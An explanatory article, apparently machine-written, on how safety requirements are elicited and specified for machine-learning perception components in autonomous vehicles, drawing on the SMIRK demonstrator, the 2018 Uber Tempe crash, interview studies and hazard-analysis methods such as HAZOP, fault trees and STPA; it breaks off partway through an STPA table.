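# Safety requirements for machine-learning components in autonomous systems: how they are elicited, where the methods fall short and what is proposed

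## What is a safety requirement for a machine-learning component?

A safety requirement states what a system, or part of it, must do or avoid so that the system does not harm people. In ordinary software, programmers implement such a requirement by writing rules. To build a machine-learning (ML) model, developers instead collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels well enough. Nobody writes the rule that the trained network uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic cone, so developers have to implement a requirement such as "detect pedestrians" indirectly, through measurable targets and the choice of training data.

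The ML model is the trained function. The ML component is the part of the system that contains one or more models, together with the code that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

A small emergency-braking system called SMIRK shows both. A Swedish group from research institutes and companies built it as an open demonstrator, which *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car and estimates the time to collision with each. When an object is on a collision course, a neural network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. A second check, called a safety cage, rejects images unlike anything in the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image, the car brakes at full power. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn that it should never be used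 in a real vehicle.

### Four levels, from the car to the training data

Safety work on such a system starts with its hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm in some conditions. The SMIRK team identified two at a workshop. The first is that the system misses a pedestrian and fails to brake, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", a full emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. The team rated ghost braking slightly less severe but much harder to control, because the driver cannot counteract it.

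These hazards lead to requirements at four levels, from highest to lowest. The first three samples below paraphrase SMIRK's requirements. The fourth comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the University of York framework that SMIRK's developers followed.

| Level | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. |
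| Component | The pedestrian recognition component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports less than 4 seconds to collision. |
| Model | For pedestrians within 80 m, the estimated position shall lie within 50 cm of the true one. |
| Data | Annotators shall record each pedestrian's position as the point of the body nearest the roadway. |

The system requirement mentions neither a camera nor a network, so it could also apply to a purely mechanical device. At component level, the radar supplies the time to collision, and the recognition component has to produce its result in time. At 72 km/h, a person standing 80 m ahead is 4 seconds away. Hawkins and colleagues want a requirement at this level to be independent of any ML technology or metric, so that it specifies what the rest of the system needs from the component.

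Model-level requirements set numbers that a developer can test. Besides the 50 cm limit, Borg and colleagues allow at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 m and require the network to process at least ten images per second. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the network may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. They word all of these as requirements on the component, but a developer can check the position and detection figures on the trained model's output.

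The data requirement matters because annotators can label the same pedestrian's position differently. A pedestrian spans an area of the image, and a parked car may hide part of the body. If one annotator marks the nearest foot and another the middle of the torso, their labels can differ by a large part of the 50 cm that the model requirement allows. The model is then trained and tested on positions that refer to different points on the body.

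Each lower-level requirement translates the one above it, and engineers need to be able to trace it back. Traceability means a documented link from each requirement to its source and to the evidence that the system meets it. Here the links run from the labelling rule to the 50 cm limit, then to the requirement that the component identify pedestrians, the braking requirement and the hazard of a missed pedestrian. The links and the evidence are used in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Even for a system as limited as SMIRK, the safety case for the one learned component draws on 34 documents and data sets.

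The "given context" matters as much as the argument. Engineers call this context the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is designed to operate. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow and centred on country roads. A 7% miss rate measured there would be weak evidence of the miss rate on a shopping street.

### Eliciting, specifying, validating, verifying

The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) treats eliciting, analysing, specifying and validating requirements as distinct parts of requirements engineering. These four activities, which are easy to confuse, start from a hazard. Verification comes later, once there is a model to test.

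Elicitation means finding out what must be required, from hazards, experts, operating conditions, data and past failures. For SMIRK, this included a hazard workshop and a good deal of borrowing. The team adapted most of its requirements from an earlier published example of pedestrian detection at crossings, took the 4-second threshold from an existing reference design, and reused a 93% accuracy figure that AMLAS gives purely as an illustration. They checked the 4 seconds against braking distances at different speeds and validated the 93% empirically. But they borrowed these figures rather than deriving them, so an accuracy of 93% may be achievable in the simulator without anyone having shown that it is enough to keep pedestrians safe.

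Specification means writing a concern as a sentence that two readers will test in the same way. The SMIRK team split its braking requirement at the phrase "if and only if". From the "if" half, they derived a requirement that the component identify pedestrians, and from the "only if" half, a requirement that it reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data.

Validating a requirement means checking that it is the right one. A safety cage could fulfil the rejection requirement just quoted and still let through a shop-window mannequin, because a mannequin very closely resembles the pedestrians in the training data. Only a separate limit on false positives, one per thousand images, covers that case. To find such weaknesses, Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review, or a simulation in which engineers build a system that meets the requirements and check whether it behaves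 safely. The SMIRK team chose review. Each reviewer read the requirements document alone, then all of them met to compare findings, and those who had raised issues later confirmed the corrections. But the reviewers came from the same organisations that had built the system. A report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommends a more demanding method, in which several teams write requirements independently and close agreement among them counts as a sign that the requirements are valid.

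Verification checks whether the model meets the requirement, regardless of whether the requirement is a good one. For a learned model, this mostly means testing on data that had no influence on training. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the traditional engineering distinction between building the system correctly (verification) and building the right system (validation). If a car needs 5 seconds to stop on a wet road but the requirement gives it only 4, the model can pass every verification test and still be unsafe.

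### Counting a detector's errors

Model-level requirements are usually stated as error rates, and the common ones are all calculated from four counts. For a pedestrian detector, a true positive is a pedestrian that it reports, and a false negative is a pedestrian that it misses. A false positive is a report of a pedestrian where there is none, and a true negative is a non-pedestrian that it correctly does not report.

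Suppose the radar hands the detector 1,000 objects, of which 100 are pedestrians and 900 are animals, cones and other things (the figures are invented):

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (100) | 93 true positives | 7 false negatives |
| Other object (900) | 9 false positives | 891 true negatives |

Three ratios summarise the table:

- Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds: 93 / (93 + 7) = 93%. The false negative rate is the remainder, 7%.
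- Precision is the share of its reports that are correct: 93 / (93 + 9) = 91.2%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: (93 + 891) / 1,000 = 98.4%.

Accuracy is the most familiar of these and the most misleading for safety purposes. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would be 90% accurate on the same 1,000 objects, because 900 of them are something else. SMIRK's first performance requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians within 80 m "with an accuracy of 93%". Read literally, this covers only pedestrians, so there are no negatives to count and the figure amounts to a recall of 93%. If a developer instead computed accuracy over all 1,000 objects, the component could make 70 errors and still pass. If 9 of those errors were false positives, the other 61 would be missed pedestrians, out of 100.

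Counting true negatives also depends on the radar, which supplies a definite list of objects. A detector that searches a whole image by itself has no natural number of places without a pedestrian, so developers often count false positives per image instead, as SMIRK's developers do.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that high recall alone does not make a detector safe either. The seven misses in the table could be seven distant people whom the detector would have found in the next image, or one person directly ahead whom it missed in seven consecutive images.

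### When a requirement counts as a safety requirement

A requirement on a component is a safety requirement only if breaking it contributes to a hazard of the system. The SMIRK team, for instance, wanted its software to be portable because it planned to move it to other simulators later. Portability was not a safety requirement, since nobody would be hurt if the software turned out to be hard to move. Hawkins and colleagues apply this test to everything beyond performance and robustness, so they count security, usability or interpretability among the ML safety requirements only where they affect how safety-critical the model's output is.

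A requirement that sounds purely technical can still pass the test. Processing ten images per second looks like a matter of computing efficiency, but a slower network detects the pedestrian later, so the car brakes later. Conversely, a phone application that sorts holiday photographs could use the same pedestrian detector with the same 7% miss rate, and the error rate would affect only quality. Even within one car, errors of the same kind can differ in how dangerous they are. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a 40 mph speed sign. Reading it as 70 is much more dangerous than reading it as 30, although each counts as one classification error.

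A component's safety requirements also depend on what surrounds it. Engineers may demand less of a model that detects pedestrians if a separate sensor that uses no machine learning also detects them, or if a human supervises the system. This only holds if the human really does supervise, and a fatal crash in 2018 was partly due to a failure to do so.

### A missing requirement: Tempe, March 2018

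On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle running a developmental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as one of the most notable examples of an accident to which failures in safety requirements contributed. The findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly support this view. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk as a contributing factor, along with the company's weak oversight of operators and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

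In its later analysis, the NTSB found that Uber's system could identify pedestrians in general, but never classified this one correctly and had no way to give her the goal of crossing where she was. The system sorted each object it detected into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted the object's path from its past movement and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along it. Pedestrians near a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing. Pedestrians elsewhere had no goal, though the system might still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it classified them as pedestrians without interruption. People often retell the case as that of a car that could not recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks, and in an earlier passage the NTSB does attribute even the failure to classify the woman to her position away from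 a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The system was also designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed, which made the first error much worse. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched several times between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. Without her earlier positions, it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms, relying on the operator to respond to the emergency.

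The ODD would not have excluded the situation. Uber allowed testing in the area at any hour, at speeds of up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads other than highways, and in weather without heavy rain or snow. None of these conditions concerned what pedestrians might do. The road that night was dry and lit, and the car was within the speed limit for testing.

Of the four levels, the gap lay above the model. Higher recall for pedestrians would have helped, since a steady classification might have produced the right path. But recall computed image by image would not have revealed that the system lost an object's history whenever its class changed, or that its predictions did not allow for people crossing between crosswalks. Those faults call for requirements that the path-prediction component consider a crossing at any point of the road and keep an object's past positions when its class changes.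 After the crash, Uber made both changes and also stopped suppressing the brakes. In the company's simulation of the crash, later software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version contained several changes, so the simulation does not show which of them would have been enough.

Uber had the information it needed to write the missing requirement. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company's training course prepared them for this by using motorised dummies as pedestrians.

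## Why can the required behaviour not simply be written down?

The requirement that Uber lacked, to allow for people crossing anywhere, can be written in one sentence. A programmer can implement it if another component has already identified which objects are pedestrians. Requirements for that component are much harder to write, because the writer has to define what a pedestrian is.

### What the 2025 survey found

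In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins ask how requirements engineering for ML differs from the traditional kind, what a safety requirement specification for ML is, what researchers have achieved, and which gaps remain. They sort the difficulties into six groups and discuss remedies for each.

| Challenge | What makes it hard | A remedy they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Concepts such as "pedestrian" have no complete definition | Specifying part of the behaviour; tools that keep labellers consistent |
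| Variability | The model has to work in rain, at night and on different roads, and researchers do not agree on what "robust" means | Requirements tied to weather, time of day and road type |
| Traceability | Retraining changes the model while the requirements stay as they were | Satisfaction arguments, which state why meeting a lower-level requirement meets the one above it |
| Data requirements | Words such as "sufficient" mean little without something to compare a dataset with | Benchmarks built from knowledge of the domain |
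| New kinds of requirement | Users and regulators want explanations, fairness and privacy | Simpler, interpretable models that approximate the original |
| Safety metrics | High recall does not guarantee safe operation | Metrics that allow for sample size and dataset coverage |

They answer the four questions broadly. They say ML differs because developers specify behaviour through data and revise it with every round of training, so a specification has to cover data and robustness as well as function. Unlike AMLAS, they also include interpretability and fairness without qualification.

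Their main finding is that little work systematically derives the requirements for an ML component from the safety requirements of the whole system, with a traceable link between the two. They add that most research on requirements for ML does not treat the component as part of a larger system. They also find that York's own guidance, AMLAS and its companion for whole systems, SACE, does not explain in detail how to write ML safety requirements or how to judge whether they are adequate. Hawkins is the lead author of AMLAS, so this is partly self-criticism.

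The York survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins reports that little work exists but names no databases, search terms or rules for including a paper, so a reader cannot tell from it alone whether a missing method does not exist or was not found. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) did publish their search protocol in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* Their search of titles in two digital libraries and two search engines returned 1,790 papers, or 795 without duplicates. Three researchers screened these independently and kept 93, and following up references brought the total to 126. They too list specification among the most common challenges, which supports the York survey on that point. But they looked at AI systems of every kind, up to July 2023, so their count does not show how many papers connect a vehicle's hazards to a model's requirements.

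### Examples in place of a definition

The required behaviour is hard to write down because the concepts involved are hard to define. In *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components*, Rahimi and colleagues (2019) give the definition of a pedestrian as their example, and note that learning from examples looks most useful in such cases. Shahbeigi and Hawkins attribute the problem to the "non-deterministic nature" of ML components. This is not quite right, because a trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, but that consistency does not establish which output is correct.

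Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair and a child on a scooter. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a cyclist who has stopped with one foot on the ground, or a passenger halfway out of a parked car. An engineer can settle each case with another rule, but every new rule has borderline cases of its own. Even a perfect definition in words would not be enough to specify the network's behaviour, because it would refer to people, feet and pavements, while the network receives only pixel values.

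Developers use labelled images in place of a written definition of a pedestrian. If one labeller marks a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian and another does not, the network learns from two different requirements, and neither appears in any document.

Labellers also disagree with themselves. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) use "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes as they label. In one experiment, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first for 81.7% of the pages. For six of the nine, the changes leaned significantly in one direction, so they were not just random slips. As a remedy, Kulesza and colleagues let labellers group and tag items before committing to a label, which Shahbeigi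 and Hawkins report improved consistency.

Whether a web page is about travel is a vaguer question than whether a person in full daylight is a pedestrian, so a driving dataset would probably have a smaller share of changed labels than the 18% found for web pages. Even a much smaller share would matter, because testers measure a detector's errors against the labels. If 5 in every 100 labels in a test set are wrong and the detector disagrees with 7 in 100, its true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. Testers therefore cannot reliably tell whether SMIRK meets its limit of 7% missed pedestrians unless the labels are considerably more reliable than the detector.

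### Specifying part of the behaviour

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, accept that nobody can specify a pedestrian completely. They suggest writing a partial specification, which lists properties that correct behaviour must have without fully defining it. Three of their examples concern a pedestrian detector.

| Property | Type | Errors it exposes |
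|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall | Necessary condition | Lorries or lamp posts reported as pedestrians |
| An object with a head, torso, arms and legs is a pedestrian | Sufficient condition | Missed people whose whole body is visible |
| Adding snow to an image does not change the answer | Invariant | Answers that depend on the weather |

Each property catches real errors, but a detector can satisfy all three and still misclassify many objects. A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the height limit and gives the same answer in snow, so it fails only the sufficient condition. A crude rule that calls every object under 8 feet a pedestrian satisfies all three properties, even though it would make the car brake for every litter bin. The exception is a 10-foot statue, for which the height limit and the sufficient condition contradict each other.

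The properties can also be wrong. The mannequin that might get past SMIRK's safety cage has a head, torso, arms and legs, so it meets the sufficient condition without being a pedestrian. A performer on stilts is a pedestrian but may be taller than 8 feet. Checking the sufficient condition may also require a second trained network, because "leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian", and that network's required behaviour would be just as hard to specify.

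Partial specifications are still useful, because engineers can argue for or against each property separately, and a program can check some properties without labels. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using them at several points in development. To get more training data, developers can add artificial snow to labelled images and keep the labels. In the running vehicle, a monitor can check the network's output against the specification and flag, for example, a pedestrian who appears to be 12 feet tall.

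The crude height rule can also serve as a fallback. If the network reports a pedestrian with low confidence and the object is under 8 feet tall, the car can treat it as a pedestrian and drive more cautiously around it. Salay and Czarnecki concede that applying this rule to every object would be unrealistic. Limiting it to low-confidence detections means the car is needlessly cautious less often.

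They also describe a way to avoid the undefined word. If a planner needs the detector only to avoid obstacles, it may be enough to detect whether an object is there, which programmers can do with ordinary code. The ML component can then improve the driving within limits that the ordinary code enforces. But a car that cannot tell people from bollards has to be more cautious and give both the same margin, or else plan for a pedestrian as if she were as predictable as a bollard.

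Nobody has shown how many properties are enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call this hard to define and rely on run-time monitoring to cover the rest. They also favour neuro-symbolic AI, which combines written rules with neural networks, but someone still has to think of the rules. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) try to reduce that dependence by searching domain knowledge for the attributes that most often accompany the concept, such as a wheelchair, so that the detector's training data can include them. However, a search for common attributes will find rare ones, such as stilts, much later. *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns* (Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann, 2023) collects patterns of ML requirements from industry, but these only standardise the form of a requirement, and the engineer must still decide its content.

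### Human vision as the benchmark

People recognise cars and pedestrians without a definition, so engineers can also specify the required behaviour by using human performance as the reference. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a testable rule: if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the vision component's decision either.

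To apply the rule, they had to measure how much change people tolerate. They chose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, contrast and random noise, with the help of a checklist of hazards in computer vision. These changes have different settings, and the same setting can ruin one photograph and hardly affect another. Hu and colleagues therefore put them all on one scale, which they call visual change:

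visual change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. Visual change is set to 0 if people cannot see the alteration or if it improves the image. For example, a brightened car that is still easy to see scores 0.507 for visual change, and a badly blurred one scores 0.985.

They then recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and had to choose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. There were 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind of change, and five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers in total.

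Sorting the answers by visual change gave two thresholds for each kind of alteration. The first is the point at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals, which was 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for contrast. The second is the point at which people start giving a different answer than they gave for the original, whether right or wrong. This was 0.91 for frost but only 0.28 for contrast, long before accuracy fell, presumably because the early changes went from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

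Each threshold becomes a requirement on the model. For frost, they are:

- The model's accuracy on frosted images, up to a visual change of 0.84, shall be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- Up to a visual change of 0.91, the model shall keep its original answer at least as often as it does under barely visible frost.

Testers can check the second requirement without any labels, which avoids the problem of inconsistent labellers.

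None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The result sounds worse than it is. ResNet50, a widely used network, recognised cars with 99.53% accuracy in the original photographs and 99.08% with random noise, a gap of 0.45 percentage points. To allow for sampling error, Hu and colleagues add 1.645 times the standard deviation, here 0.61 points, and the total must not exceed zero:

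0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45

With a standard deviation of that size, a model would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. A model that scored 99.53% on clean images would need 100.5% on noisy ones, which is impossible. The verdict therefore partly reflects the size of the samples, 200 batches of 50 images. The differences in accuracy are more informative. They were mostly below half a point for the models trained on ordinary photographs, but one model trained on very small images fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Hu and colleagues are not surprised by the failures, since nobody had trained these models on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

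### Why matching human vision may not make a car safe

Both requirements compare the model's results on altered images with its own results on the originals. Hu and colleagues illustrate the accuracy requirement with three photographs of cars, of which ResNet50 recognises one. It also recognises a third of the brightened versions, so it meets the requirement with an accuracy of 33%. A developer therefore needs a separate figure for how accurate the model must be on unaltered images, and the experiment with people does not supply one.

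The requirements also apply only up to the threshold at which people fail. Beyond it, for example in very thick frost, the model may fail too and still comply. A sensible driver who cannot see slows down, but whether the car does so depends on a requirement for another component.

The participants also saw only still photographs, each for a fifth of a second, whereas a driver can watch a figure at the roadside for several seconds and see it move. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, citing earlier work on the same idea, describe the standard as what a human driver can detect, which is a different and probably higher standard. The thresholds differ between kinds of image. On a collection of very small pictures, the first frost threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Hu and colleagues say manufacturers can reuse the data only for the same task and the same kind of image. A manufacturer would therefore have to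 repeat the experiment with its own cameras, and with pedestrians instead of cars.

Finally, a machine that sees well can still cause accidents, as people with good eyesight do. No requirement about frost or blur would have stopped the Uber car in Tempe from discarding the woman's earlier positions. Hu and colleagues claim only to cover reliability, which is one aspect of correctness. For that purpose, the benchmark has an advantage over an arbitrary list of image distortions because it provides a reason for each limit, but it does not set a limit on how often the car may hit someone.

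### What engineers report

Companies that build these systems must be doing something else if the required behaviour is so hard to specify. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. They found the interviewees, who included system architects, ML engineers, product owners and a safety engineer, mostly by contacting the Swedish car industry. They later discussed the results at a workshop with about 20 participants.

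Breaking requirements down from one level to the next was the most common topic. It came up in every interview, and 90% of the participants discussed it. Some participants described a traditional process. One of them began with a limit of one collision in a billion hours, drew up an architecture and divided the limit among its parts. Another participant rejected that process for the vehicle as a whole, because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". This engineer's team would start with a rough set of requirements and learn from road tests how it wanted the car to behave. Testing is then a source of requirements as well as a check on them, so a situation that never occurs in the tests may end up with no requirement.

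The interviewees could often work out roughly how accurate a system had to be from what the function had to do, but they found it much harder to say what this meant for the data and the annotations (the labels that people add to images). One described a chain of translations, from system requirements to developers and from developers to data, in which "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another could measure the sharpness of an image objectively but could not predict how it would affect the model's performance. These engineers had most trouble between the component and its data, whereas Shahbeigi and Hawkins stress the earlier step from the system to the component.

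Even concepts that might seem purely geometric caused trouble when they were left undefined. Labelling whether another vehicle was in the car's own lane caused "a lot of confusion among annotators". One interviewee asked which lane is the car's own when it is changing lanes. Some roads also have double lane lines, and it is not obvious which line counts.

Numerical targets were no easier to set. One participant wondered whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision was only 50%, so that half of all reports were false. Another had received clear and precise requirements from clients, but found that no one could meet them with the data the clients sent. The interviewees did not disclose their companies' targets for reasons of confidentiality, so the study shows that engineers find targets hard to set, but not whether the targets they choose are good.

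The participants were nineteen volunteers from one country's industry, so their answers cannot establish how common these problems are elsewhere. The percentages also need care because the interviews were held in groups. Only 37% of participants discussed traceability, but others may have said nothing because they agreed with a colleague who had just spoken, so the low figure does not mean the topic is minor.

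### Requirements that go out of date

A requirement may be correct when someone writes it and become wrong later. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that shortcuts cause later. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) applies the idea to requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date, and that nobody has corrected. Between March and June 2025, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each. They report 13 companies, but their list of interviewees names only 11, with Volvo and Zenseact each appearing twice.

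They distinguish several ways the debt builds up. In "semantic drift", the documented requirements no longer describe what the model does. For instance, a team might add predictions of where objects will move while the document still covers only detecting them. A validation backlog arises when new versions of the software arrive faster than testers can check them. Safety assurance lags when the hazard analysis and evidence still describe an earlier design.

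Changing a sensor can invalidate test evidence even if the requirements stay the same. Suppose the SMIRK team replaced its camera with one of the same resolution but a wider view. A pedestrian 80 m away would cover fewer pixels, so the miss rate measured with the old camera would not be valid evidence for the new one.

Saeeda and Abraham's participants described changing requirements, postponed checks and missing documentation, which the researchers then classified as debt. Some of the categories are based on little evidence. The one for outdated verification results draws on a remark that computing will move "into quantum in the future". Saeeda and Abraham recommend a register of overdue checks, safety cases that teams update with each retraining, and versioned links between data, models and requirements. They did not test these remedies, measure the debt or connect it to any failure on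 the road.

This study and the earlier one both come from Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg and draw mainly on the Swedish car industry, so their agreement on traceability and changing specifications is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

In the 2026 interviews, an ML engineer said the main requirement for a new model was that if it did something worse than the previous version, it had to make up for this with an improvement elsewhere that might matter more. That rule could allow an update that makes a detector miss more pedestrians but recognise lorries better. Only a fixed limit on missed pedestrians would prevent this, and someone has to derive that limit from the harm a miss can cause.

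## What do hazard analyses contribute?

A hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could hurt someone, and engineers normally derive safety requirements from its results. Kochanthara and colleagues reviewed how the car industry elicited safety requirements for combinations of AI and ordinary software before GPT models. They selected 102 studies from 2,097 articles and found nine distinct processes, with 38 techniques for carrying out the steps.

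Three families of hazard analysis differ in where they start. Guide-word analysis starts with a component's output and identifies how it could deviate from what the designers intended. A fault tree starts with an accident and traces its causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the commands that control a system and identifies when each would be dangerous. SMIRK is small enough to try all three on its two hazards, the missed pedestrian and ghost braking. These applications are illustrations, not results that Borg and colleagues obtained.

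### Guide words

The best-known guide-word method is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which chemical engineers devised for pipes and vessels. A team takes one flow at a time, states what it should be, and applies a fixed list of words such as "no", "more" and "late" to identify possible deviations. For each deviation, the team discusses possible causes, consequences and ways to prevent it.

In a learned detector, the flow is the stream of reports that it sends to the braking software.

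| Guide word | Deviation | Effect on the car | Requirement it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A pedestrian, but no report | No braking | A limit on missed pedestrians |
| More | A report, but no pedestrian | Ghost braking | A limit on false positives |
| Other than | A report one metre from the true position | Someone in the car's path seems to stand beside it | A limit on position error |
| Late | A correct report after a long delay | Braking starts later | A time limit for each image |
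| Part of | Two people side by side, but one report | The car may respond to the wrong one | Separate reports for people who overlap in the image |

SMIRK already has numerical limits for the first four rows. The fifth row is easy to overlook, because a tester who counts images rather than people would record it as a success. A team can fill in such a table in an afternoon without knowing anything about neural networks.

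The method is less useful for finding causes. "No flow" in a pipe has few likely causes, such as a closed valve, an empty tank or a burst. A neural network may give "no report" because of low sun, an unusual coat or a wheelchair that never appeared in the training data, and the guide word "no" does not help analysts think of these. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy et al., 2022) describes the established analyses as a poor match for autonomous systems, their sensors and machine learning, and proposes an adaptation for perception.

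A HAZOP of one component can also miss what the next component does with its output. A team studying only Uber's classifier could have recorded the deviation "bicycle instead of pedestrian" and judged its effect small, because the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions was in the path-prediction component.

### Fault trees

A fault tree has one unwanted event at the top. Below it, analysts write the events that could cause it, joined by OR if any one is enough or by AND if all must happen together. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* cites 2019 work on automated driving that used fault trees to derive safety requirements for cooperative valet parking.

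SMIRK needs two trees, one for each hazard:

- Missed pedestrian: the radar does not report the person, OR the network does not recognise them, OR the safety cage rejects the image, OR the brakes do not respond.
- Ghost braking: the radar reports an object on a collision course, AND the network takes it for a pedestrian, AND the safety cage accepts the image.

The safety cage appears in both fault trees, under an OR gate for missed pedestrians and an AND gate for ghost braking. A stricter cage therefore prevents some ghost braking but causes some missed pedestrians. If the network misses 7% of pedestrians and the cage rejects 3% of the images in which the network was right, the car fails to respond to 1 − 0.93 × 0.97 = 9.8% of pedestrians. The 7% limit must therefore apply to the network and the cage together, because a limit on the network alone would allow the extra 2.8 percentage points.

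The first tree can include the driver through an AND gate, because a missed pedestrian leads to a collision only if the driver also fails to brake. Adding the driver does not help if the brakes have failed, since the driver and the system use the same brakes.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to using techniques such as fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for AI at all. In FMEA, engineers examine how each part of a system could fail. Both techniques were developed for hardware, where parts wear out or break at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. A network that does not recognise wheelchair users will keep missing them, so an average time between failures is a poor measure of the risk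 to them.

Her objection tells against the probabilities more than against the trees. That a stricter cage adds missed pedestrians follows from the way SMIRK's parts are connected, whether they fail at random or not. But putting numbers on the tree is risky, because a shared cause can defeat two safeguards at once. Suppose the network misses 7% of pedestrians and drivers miss 10%. If the misses were independent, both would fail in 0.7% of encounters. Now suppose that one encounter in ten takes place in fog, where the network misses 43% and drivers 55%, and that in clear weather the figures are 3% and 5%. The averages are still 7% and 10%, but both now fail in about 2.5% of encounters:

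0.1 × 0.43 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.025

The figures are invented, but fog does affect both cameras and eyes. Khlaaf recommends starting with a clear statement of the operating conditions and with frameworks that assess whole systems, such as the US military's MIL-STD-882E.

### STPA on the braking system, step by step

Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. Khlaaf stresses that safety work has to cover this case, since a system can cause harm by fulfilling its purpose. Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA with a wider view of the system that includes controllers, actuators, sensors, human operators and the environment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that STPA is widely used in aviation and the car industry.

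The analysis begins with losses, which are unwanted outcomes, and the hazards that lead to them. For SMIRK, the losses are injury to a pedestrian and injury to people in the car or the car behind, and the hazards are the two already named.

Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information they use. SMIRK's braking software and the driver are both controllers, and each acts on a picture of the situation called a process model. The software's model comes from the radar, the network and the safety cage, while the driver's comes from what she sees through the windscreen and what she believes SMIRK will do. The learned detector is not a controller in this diagram, but its errors distort the braking software's process model.

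In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the team considers each for full braking, SMIRK's only command.

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking |
| Given | The software brakes when nobody is in the car's path |
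| Given too early or too late | The software brakes long before it needs to, or when the car can no longer stop |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian |

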